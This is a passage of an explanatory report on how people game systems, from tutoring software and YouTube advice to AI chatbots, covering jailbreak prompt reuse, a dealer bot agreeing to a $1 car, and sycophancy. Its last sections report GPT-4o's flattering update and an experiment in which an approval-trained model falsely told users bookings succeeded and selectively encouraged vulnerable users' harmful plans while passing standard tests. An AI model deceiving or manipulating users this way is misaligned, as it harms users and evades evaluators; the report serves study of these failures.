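|---|---|---|
| Second player in the trust game, US | 75% | 34% |
| Second player in the trust game, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, US | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Weaker guilt may explain part of the American result in the trust game. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants. Distrust can't explain the result, because the second player already knew that the AI had cooperated.

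Karpus and colleagues say the tendency to exploit machines is "absent" in Japan, but their data support a weaker claim. Japanese participants also cooperated less with the AI than with humans in the trust game. That gap could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference. The contrast between the countries was clear in the trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma on its own. The Japanese participants all came from one crowdsourcing site, so they may not represent the country.

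How people treat a machine may also depend on who bears its losses. An American who takes 100 points from an AI may assume that nobody is worse off. Experiments differ in who receives the machine's earnings, and *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* compared versions in which they went to its programmer, another participant, the machine itself or nobody.

People can treat an AI worse than a person even when the AI is acting for someone else. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), a language model made some decisions on behalf of another participant, and people made choices that reduced the total payoff in all five games. But some differences were tiny. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer that people would accept averaged 4.17 from the AI and 4.12 from a person. Players who didn't know whether they were dealing with a person or an AI behaved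 much as they did with people.

These games measure how willing people are to take an obvious advantage. They don't show how people look for one, because the rules were on the screen. They also don't show whether people come back to use it again; in the study by Karpus and colleagues, each person played only once.

### People who sell the rules

A trick spreads faster when somebody makes a business of teaching it. Bishop (2020), in *Algorithmic experts*, studied two Americans who advise YouTube creators, Matthew Patrick and Matt Gielen. Patrick, known as MatPat, ran a channel with 11 million subscribers, where his videos about the algorithm got millions of views each. If one viewer in a hundred follows the advice in a video with a million views, 10,000 people try the same thing. Gielen became known for an article on reverse engineering the algorithm, then built a consultancy and a speaking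 career on it.

Both men present their advice as science. Gielen recommended yellow thumbnails because of how the eye responds to the colour, and used a chart of views against video length to argue that videos should last 10 to 13 minutes. But the chart didn't show who had made each video or what it was about. Experienced creators may make longer videos and also have more viewers. In that case, a beginner would gain nothing by adding five minutes to her videos.

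The experts can't easily run better tests. Patrick wanted to ask his subscribers to leave his channel and rejoin, to see whether new subscribers brought more views, but he admitted he had never dared to because he might lose some of them. The experts' data also come mostly from channels about subjects like gaming, gadgets and animation, so the results may not apply to a channel about parenting. Bishop calls the mixture of data, assumption and opinion they sell "algorithmic lore". In conversation, vloggers introduced their theories with phrases like "I feel like", but much of that caution disappears when someone presents a theory as a chart in a lecture.

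Bishop also argues that the experts' advice mostly serves YouTube, although they present themselves as its adversaries. Gielen told creators to keep each channel to a single topic, which makes the channel easier to recommend and to sell to advertisers. When a trick annoys users, the company can change the rule. In 2011 and 2012, when YouTube rewarded clicks, a group of women known as the Reply Girls got millions of views by putting their cleavage in their thumbnails. YouTube then gave more weight to how long people watched.

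Phone directories, brokers who rent out credit card accounts and makers of résumé templates make tricks easier to use. Their customers don't need to understand the system, so one discovery can reach many people who would never have made it themselves.

Bad advice lasts longest where customers can't check it. A caller finds out at once that a phone number no longer works, so a directory full of dead numbers will lose its visitors. A borrower who rents an account sees her score some weeks later, but she can't be sure what it would have been without the rental. Creators who pay for advice on visibility have the same problem as those who tried posting at six, so some will sincerely credit useless advice for their success.

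### Who gets to know

Access to this information depends partly on money. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit organisation founded in 2016, collected members' observations of changes on YouTube in a shared log. Membership cost between $75 and $500 a year, and many of the vloggers Bishop interviewed said they couldn't afford it. One of them, Lucy, who was a student when the guild began, told Bishop, "I don't know anything about algorithm changes if they happen."

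A creator's contacts also affect how easily they learn the rules. Melanie belonged to a private Facebook group for full-time video makers, who normally need a large following. Even a group for small YouTubers in London asked for proof that applicants lived locally and posted regularly, and preferred people its members already knew. A creator with a large audience can also ask thousands of followers what they see, while a beginner has hardly anyone to ask. Successful creators can therefore learn the rules more easily, which may help them grow further.

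The vloggers who described good experiences with the algorithm tended to be white and middle class. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, argued in a video that YouTube's recommendations lead from one white creator to another. She couldn't prove this with the information she had, and ten interviews can't settle it either, but they do show how hard it is for someone outside the best-informed groups to tell discrimination from bad luck.

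Other evidence suggests that steering a system doesn't take special skill. In the music experiment, people over 35 responded about as strongly as younger ones, although the younger ones relied more on quick skips. Frequent users of music services responded more to the promise of recommendations than occasional users, perhaps because they cared more about the result. In the Kenya experiment, being good with technology gave people only a small advantage. But the researchers in both experiments told participants what the system rewarded, or at least what it was measuring. Differences in money and contacts matter most when people still have to find this out for themselves.

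Nobody has measured how much income people lose by learning a trick late. Finding one is also riskier for some people than for others. A freelancer with other work can risk a few points of her score on an experiment, but one who pays her rent from the site may lose her next client if it fails.

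## How students get answers out of tutoring software without learning

A student using tutoring software, unlike a freelancer whose score is secret, can try a trick as often as she likes and see within seconds whether it worked, but she may finish the lesson without learning anything. According to Baker's *Gaming the System*, researchers first reported this kind of gaming in 1973, when students used computers through teletype machines. Researchers have since measured it more closely than the gaming of almost any other kind of software that helps people.

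### How a tutoring program gives help

Much of the research concerns Cognitive Tutors, maths programs that about 5% of US middle and high schools were using by 2004. The programs break a problem into steps and check each answer as the student enters it. A student who is stuck can ask for a hint. If she asks again, she gets a more specific one, and the last hint gives the answer.

The program also estimates which skills the student has and uses the estimate to choose her next exercises. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that she has a skill. Students with the skill get a step right 90% of the time, and students without it guess right 20% of the time. Out of 100 students like her, 36 would answer correctly because they have the skill and 12 by luck, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 36 in 48, or 75%. But if the students without the skill are guessing between two options, 30 of them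 would answer correctly instead of 12, and the estimate should rise only to 55%.

Students game tutoring programs in two main ways. Some click through the hints without reading them until they reach the answer. Others guess quickly, for instance by entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Many programs let students move on only when they get steps right at the first attempt, which should defeat both tricks. But a patient student can still advance without learning, because programs eventually run out of new problems and repeat old ones, and teachers sometimes move slow students on.

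### Watching students and reading logs

For *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on scatterplots. Two observers worked in separate classes. Each watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed beforehand, while appearing to look at someone else. Students spent 3% of their time gaming the software, and the observers saw 24% of them do it at least once.

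The researchers must have missed some gaming, because they watched each student only about eight times. A student who gamed 10% of the time had a 43% chance of not being caught. The researchers also learned little about the students they did catch. They saw gaming in 3% of their 563 observations, or about 17 times, and they caught 17 students, so they probably saw nearly all of them gaming only once.

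Researchers can detect gaming from software logs, which record every action. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) divided the logs of a chemistry tutor into clips of eight actions. Two researchers looked for signs such as systematic guessing and judged that 39 of the 117 clips showed gaming. Researchers can train a detector on clips labelled this way, or write rules by hand, such as a minimum time for reading a hint.

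Gaming detectors don't always work in new settings. Baker, Corbett and colleagues explain in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* that a new class may develop its own tricks, and that the same trick can look different in the logs of another lesson. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* that this is still a problem. They also added simulated gaming to real student records and found that random guessing in particular tended to make programs worse at predicting what students would get right.

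Baker, Walonoski and colleagues report in *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* that, across the tutoring systems studied by 2008, 10–40% of students gamed the software at least some of the time. In *The Help Tutor*, Roll, Aleven and McLaren cite a study in which 30% of students' actions were rapid, consecutive requests for hints. The software's design seems to explain much of the variation in gaming. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which features such as abstract hints and poorly designed toolbars accounted for up to 56% of it, more than five times as much as students' own traits.

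### Whether gaming causes poor learning

In the 2004 study, students who gamed more did worse on a test after the lesson. The correlation was −0.38, slightly stronger than the 0.32 correlation between scores before and after the lesson. Chatting about other things had a weaker link with the final score, and that link could have been due to chance. But the students who gamed most also knew very little at the start, so Baker and colleagues compared them with students who began equally far behind.

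| Group | Students | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, equally low start | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Everyone never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The 24-point gap between the first two groups is large, but one of them had only eight students, so it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The students may also have differed in ways the first test didn't measure, such as how easily they gave up. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, because the eight students spent about as much time on other distractions as everyone else.

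Students can still be thinking while they game tutoring software. Zhang and colleagues asked ten students to think aloud while they worked. When gaming, the students often talked at greater length and were more likely to notice their errors, but they planned less. They seem to have been reacting to the program's feedback instead of working out what to do next.

*Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help* (Murray and VanLehn, 2005) gives better evidence about cause, because its 60 students were randomly assigned to two versions of a calculus tutor. Students using one version had to wait ten seconds for a hint. They were warned of the delay and asked to request help only if they really needed it. They made 7.4 requests on average, compared with 22.8 in the other group.

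In both groups, students who asked for fewer hints scored higher, even after accounting for what they knew at the start. If the requests had caused the low scores, cutting them by two thirds should have helped, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. Among students who began with lower scores, those whom the tutor discouraged gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others gained 1.8, a difference that could again be due to chance (p = 0.099). The most likely explanation for both studies' results is that gaming does some harm to weaker students, but much of the correlation arises because struggling students game more.

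### Attempts to stop it

Designers introduced multi-stage hints partly because students had overused an earlier feature that gave the answer on demand. Students then clicked through the stages to reach the answer. After designers added delays, a few students in Murray and VanLehn's study found a way to trigger the tutor's automatic help repeatedly without asking for it.

Baker and colleagues had warned of such an "arms race" the year before. Baker later wrote in *Closing the Loop* that making gaming harder appears to lead students to new strategies, but he cites Murray and VanLehn's study, which reports only "a few instances". Students clearly can find new tricks, but we can't tell from this how many do.

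Baker writes that when a teacher tells a student to stop gaming the software, the student typically starts again as soon as the teacher walks away. A colleague of his found that students in her laboratory stopped when she asked them to, so a laboratory test could make a warning look much more effective than it would be in a classroom.

Software can detect gaming when no teacher is present. In 2006, Baker and other researchers tested a tutor with an animated character. When a student gamed the tutor, the character looked displeased and gave the student extra exercises on the skipped material. According to *Closing the Loop*, this and other systems that detect and respond to gaming have reduced it, and some have improved learning. But they take a long time to build and are hard to extend to new lessons.

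Designers can also make the help itself harder to abuse. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) tested a tutor that predicted when students needed help and offered, unprompted, a partly worked step that they still had to do some work to use. These students made an average of 6 hint requests within 17 seconds of starting a step, compared with 15 in the control group. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because students who have just received a hint have less reason to ask for one.

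### Chatbots that withhold the answer

Students rarely need a trick to get answers from an ordinary chatbot. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) classified 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students on a university course. More than 95% explained the material or solved the problem outright. But the amount of help added little to predictions of exam results once the researchers accounted for students' earlier grades and their behavior in the conversations.

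The best-known test of withholding answers took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of students practising maths. One group had only textbooks and notes, and another had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). All of them then took a test without AI. The table uses the results given in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, with the textbook group set at 100.

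| | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Bastani and colleagues say that students tried to use the plain chatbot as a "crutch". GPT Tutor, which withheld the answers, largely avoided the harm. Its users solved more than twice as many practice problems as students who worked without AI, but did no better on the test. A school that judged the three options by practice problems solved would have ranked the plain chatbot above the textbook and greatly overrated GPT Tutor.

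Limits on answers also work only if students accept them. According to *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), one tutor for mathematical proofs was told not to give solutions, but students who persisted could still get them. Its designers had chosen not to block answers completely. In interviews for *Relying on LLMs* (2026), students opposed limits on answers, and two said they would switch to another model if one refused. Four of the five who had used language models to complete quizzes admitted copying answers when a deadline was close, though all five preferred to understand the solution when they had time. There were too few interviews to show how common switching is.

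Strict limits can also fail students who are trying to learn. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, studied 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor that never solved the problem for the student. With each further turn that a student remained stuck, the odds of recovering on the next turn fell by 12.7%. After a scripted question failed, students recovered 28.1% of the time if the tutor repeated it and 39.8% of the time if the tutor addressed their mistake. The tutor's responses weren't randomly assigned, so the difference may partly reflect which students got which response. But students who left early had often been answering repeated questions about concepts without reaching the calculation.

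### Testing students without the assistant

The gap between assisted and unassisted work also appears outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that they have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. High school students' time fell by 31.3%, while ten-year-olds' hardly changed.

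On supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. If students would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right, they would have got about 53% right with a supervisor and 74% without one. An operator that saw only the unsupervised results would conclude that students were getting better at word problems.

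The true fall in scores on supervised tests could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The practice and test records also came from separate datasets, so the researchers had to infer that lost practice caused the lower scores. But it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would move scores on the two kinds of test in opposite directions.

AI doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. In their own experiment, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay, and a random half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those who'd had access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

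Students who had AI do the work for them submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI. When they wrote another essay without help a week later, the advantage was gone. Anyone grading only the first essays would have thought these students had learned the most. The result is suggestive at best, because fewer than ten students used AI only in this way, and they chose to do so themselves.

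Asking students how they feel about an assistant doesn't reliably show whether they learned. Students with access to AI enjoyed the task 11% more and scored better on the test, but they rated their own knowledge no higher than the other students did. A survey of how much they thought they had learned would have missed this gain, and in other cases it could miss a loss. Satisfaction and the number of completed exercises can rise whether or not students learn, just as a phone menu's containment rate can rise whether or not callers get the help they need.

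A drop in shortcuts doesn't show that students learned more. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered students towards using AI to support their own work, and four of them raised later test scores. In another, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results. Similarly, Murray and VanLehn's delay reduced hint requests without a clear gain in learning.

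Some recent trials test students on new material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, followed 165 pupils in five UK schools. Pupils who had help from the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, and those who had only human tutors solved 60.7%.

The test also has to stay hidden from the assistant, because a tutor that knows the questions can raise scores by coaching students only on those. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, using new questions written by former exam writers. The tutors saw each student's mistakes on a first test but never saw the questions on the final test, and the AI tutors were told not to guess its contents. Under those conditions, AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

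## How people probe and pressure AI assistants

Just by persisting, students got one AI tutor to give them solutions it had instructions to withhold. People can try the same with any AI assistant (a language model that answers requests in conversation). Some want material the assistant refuses to provide, such as sexual text. Others want a concession from a company's bot, such as a discount or refund. Still others want an assistant to agree with them or praise their work.

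### How assistants differ from older systems

An AI assistant replies in words within seconds, whereas a phone menu offers a few fixed options and a credit score is only a number. A user whose request fails may also be told why, although the reason may be wrong. She can then rephrase the request or start again with little effort. A job applicant who tries a trick on an employer may wait weeks for an answer and can't easily apply again.

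In many products, a new conversation starts with no record of the last one, so the assistant treats a user's tenth attempt like her first, even though she remembers what she already tried. Models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If she changed a word in between, she may wrongly conclude that the word made the difference.

One model can serve millions of people, so a trick that works for one may work for many others until the operator changes the model. Users may not know when that happens. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in about a year. It didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

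Some assistants now remember earlier conversations with a user. Such an assistant could take account of her earlier attempts, but whatever she has said about herself, true or false, can also affect later replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured one such effect in 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited each model to agree with a user, and counted how often it endorsed something it should have corrected or qualified. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by about seven percentage points.

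A previous conversation containing personal details also raised the rate, even when the details were someone else's, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the model having information about the user. Long analytical text with no personal details lowered the rate slightly. The users were invented and each test ended after one reply, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of real use.

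### Getting what the assistant refuses

The best public evidence of what people ask for comes from two large collections of conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the researchers publish their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where visitors could try and compare 25 models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) re-examines the 777,453 English conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*.

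The share of troubling messages depends heavily on what researchers count.

| Counted by | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | User messages that at least one of two toxicity detectors flagged | 10.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | User messages that both detectors flagged | 3.7% |
| Zheng, Chiang and colleagues | Conversations with a flagged message from either side | 5.4% |
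| Zeng and colleagues | User messages flagged as toxic or as hostile to the assistant | 5.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Estimated mistreatment of the assistant, after removing false alarms | 0.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Estimated attempts to override the assistant's rules, after removing false alarms | 0.35% |

The 10.5% figure is a poor measure of how often people try to get around a refusal. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual, and someone can ask for a sexual story without trying to trick the assistant. Both services were also free and required no account, which probably attracted people who wanted to make such requests anonymously.

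The 0.35% figure is closer to what we want to know, but it could be too low. Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the flagged messages and used the results to remove false alarms. This correction can't add cases the detectors missed. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four missed cases of some kind. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that the detectors miss a lot.

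Many people who try to override the rules copy a prompt from somebody else. Zhao and colleagues counted uses of seven prompts circulating online. The counts of internet addresses that used each prompt add up to 1,297, or 0.6% of all addresses in WildChat, though the true share is lower if some addresses used several prompts. In the other collection, 6,403 messages matched the patterns for override attempts, but they contained only 2,199 different texts. Pressure of this kind was also most common in a user's first message, which fits the idea that people arrive with a prompt prepared.

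The WildChat figures also suggest that people reuse prompts that work. The prompt with the most users succeeded 16% of the time and averaged 4.4 uses per address, while another succeeded 62% of the time and averaged 18.5. Of the seven prompts, the two with the lowest success rates also had the fewest uses per address. But there were only seven prompts, and "success" means only that a detector flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic. Persistent users may also have been better at making a prompt work.

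People may also choose the model that refuses least. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt to get around a model's safeguards if their detector flagged any of the user's messages. Such conversations made up 3% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat, which seldom gave a flagged reply, and 23% of those with Vicuna-33B, which nearly always did. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of first messages containing harassment, which users sent before the model had replied, also varied greatly between models. A few people running scripts could account for some of these differences, since the collection contains many near-identical messages.

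An operator can undo much of what users have learned with a single update. In April and May 2023, the detectors flagged a larger share of ChatGPT's messages in WildChat than of users' messages. The share of flagged replies then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update OpenAI released on June 27. We can therefore infer little about the models of late 2026 from the success rates in these collections. The habit of copying prompts is more likely to have lasted, because it takes almost no effort.

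### How people react to refusals

People dislike some kinds of refusal from an AI assistant more than others. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans each rated eight replies to questions that sounded harmless. The researchers gave them a good or bad reason for asking. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book, or looking for jokes to turn against a group of people.

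Some replies were full answers, and others were flat refusals, refusals with an explanation or offers of something related. Another type, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave general information but left out the useful details, without stating that it was a refusal. Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Whether they had a good or bad reason for asking made little difference overall.

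Zheng, Hu and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but it has a drawback that the ratings don't measure. An honest user who gets a deliberately vague answer may think it's the best available and stop looking, much as a TikTok creator may not know that the platform has hidden her video. A vague answer does give someone with bad intentions less to learn from. Explaining the refusal was less popular, but it lets an honest user know to look elsewhere.

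The participants were playing a role and saw one prewritten reply at a time, so the study can't show whether a gentler refusal makes people less likely to try again. The conversation logs offer some evidence of how people react to refusals. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile message from the user were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies, allowing for factors such as conversation length. Hostile messages were also more likely after an apology, though the link was weaker. Their hostility detector flagged 3.2% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.7% of the others.

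This doesn't prove that refusing or apologising makes people angry, because someone who is already angry, or is asking for something unacceptable, is more likely to get either response. When the researchers allowed for whether the user's previous message was hostile, both links weakened but didn't disappear. More than half of the genuine apologies they checked did nothing to fix the problem, which would be a good reason for a user to lose patience.

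Some people are hostile to a bot because of why it contacted them. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour after moderators had removed their toxic comments. In the 553 conversations, 21% of users were hostile or trolled the bot, for instance by swearing at it, dismissing it or trying to make it break its rules. About as many reflected on their own behaviour. The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side.

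At first the researchers invited people to discuss their removed comment, and the bot began by asking why they had written it. Partway through, the researchers switched to inviting people to talk more generally about how they used Reddit, and told the bot to be more casual. Hostility fell from 29% of conversations to 11%, while reflection rose from 12% to 34%. But only 9% of people accepted the later invitation, compared with 20% for the earlier one, so some of the angriest people may have ignored it. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone.

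Better conversations didn't lead to detectably better behaviour. In the following month, people who had talked to the bot were about as toxic on Reddit as a control group who had agreed to take part but never talked to it. A polite conversation with a bot is therefore weak evidence that someone will follow its advice.

### Winning concessions from a company's bot

In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT and asked it to write code, which it did. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), his screenshots spread online and other people began to test the bot. One of them got it to agree to sell a car for $1, though the agreement wasn't legally binding.

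Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, noticed the unusual traffic and shut the bot down on that dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said people had spent hours trying to make the bot misbehave and it had mostly resisted. Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused requests and kept steering the conversation back to cars. The company could use the failed attempts to strengthen the bot's limits, even though the bot had no memory of them.

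Several hundred dealers were using Fullpath's chatbots, so one person's discovery could have worked on many other sites. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that journalists tried to get that deal from other dealers' bots and failed. It is unclear whether Fullpath had fixed the problem or the original success was lucky. Horwitz's account is also self-interested, but it suggests that, as with the Edgenuity pupils, the public mostly heard about the tricks that worked.

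The people who tested the dealer's bot mostly seem to have wanted a joke, and nobody got a cheap car. Taco Bell customers also played jokes on the voice AI that took drive-through orders. In one video, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* reports that this "seemingly crashed the system". IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* instead describes the system passing the customer to an employee almost at once. If so, the order had much the same effect as pressing zero on a phone menu to reach a person.

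The videos got millions of views, but pranks were probably a tiny share of orders. The system had handled about two million orders by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *When AI Takes Your Order*, so even 1,000 pranks would have been one order in 2,000. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch* reports that customers also complained of glitches or felt uncomfortable with the AI.

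Ordinary failures seem to have been a much larger problem than pranks. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* describes a 2025 test in which researchers posed as customers on 120 visits to three chains that used voice AI. Employees had to step in on 30% of the orders at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles. The article favours the company that supplies Bojangles, and the researchers made only a small number of visits to each chain.

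Taco Bell responded by advising its restaurants to monitor the AI closely and use staff alongside it at busy times, according to Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025). The company nevertheless expanded voice AI from about 500 restaurants to more than 890 by July 2026, as Revell (2026) reports in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*.

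Letting a bot issue refunds exposes its operator to financial loss as well as embarrassment. A bot that accepts a photograph as evidence that a product arrived damaged is relying on a proxy that AI has made easy to fake. The dealer and drive-through cases don't show how often customers fake such photographs. An operator could ask for the product back before paying, but that would burden customers whose goods really were damaged and, for small claims, might cost more than the fraud.

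### Pushing an assistant to agree

A user who objects to an assistant's answer may well be right, and an assistant that never changed its answer would be much less useful. It is a problem when an assistant changes its answer even though the user has given no good reason. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users or flatter them sycophancy.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models to find when in training models start giving in to users' objections. The versions ranged from "base" models, which have learned only to predict text, to finished assistants. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version that had been trained further to be an assistant sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained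 versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

If an assistant often gives in to objections even when its answer is correct, its change of mind is weak evidence that the user was right. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user objects to every answer. If it gives in 60% of the time, whether its answer was right or wrong, it abandons 48 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so four out of five of the changes are mistakes.

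The detectors applied to the conversation logs flag toxic or hostile text, so they can't be used to count people who politely press for agreement. Many of these people probably don't realise they are pressing. Someone who asks what is good about her business plan may just want encouragement, and then mistake the reply for an independent judgement. Unlike a borrower who games a credit score, she is likely to suffer much of the harm herself.

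Some users notice the flattery and form their own theories about its cause. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some blamed a business decision to keep people using ChatGPT, while others blamed users. About 0.05% of the discussion named training on human feedback as the main cause. In response, some people stopped chatting with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks.

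### When assistants learn from approval

Users learn what gets a good reply from an assistant, and operators train assistants to give replies that people like. In a common method, people compare or rate replies, and the operator trains a second model to predict their judgments. The operator then trains the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that human feedback is still central to training assistants, though operators now also use other methods, and that most of this feedback captures short-term preferences. Approval is a proxy for whether a reply helped, since someone can approve of a reply that later harms them.

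Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked how strongly such ratings favour agreement in three public collections. In one, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because it often occurred when the user was right.

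The collections differed most when the user was wrong. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to study people's differing values, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The kinds of questions and replies also differed, so we can't say how much of the gap was due to the raters. But an operator that learns from users' reactions to their own conversations is in a situation more like Chatbot Arena's.

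OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025. It had added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The resulting update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the model sometimes validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger or encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

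OpenAI's usual tests hadn't stopped the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. Their approval was a poor check on the model, because OpenAI had also used approval to train it and it had learned to please users.

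OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. It also said that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and announce even subtle updates.

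A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown that this could go much further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking.

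In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information it had about them, and it encouraged them while giving the others appropriate advice.

Such targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model gives harmful advice to 90% of them, only 1.8% of all users receive it, and a tester who checks 50 random users has a 40% chance of seeing none of it. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and its scores were no different from the original model's.

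The researchers also tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking case, though, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings but taught it to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

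The users in these experiments were models told what to reward, so the results show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens in real products. OpenAI's update is evidence that a milder version of the problem can reach the public. Williams and colleagues also warn that if an assistant has memory, a user's feedback could make it behave harmfully only with her, even if she never intended it.

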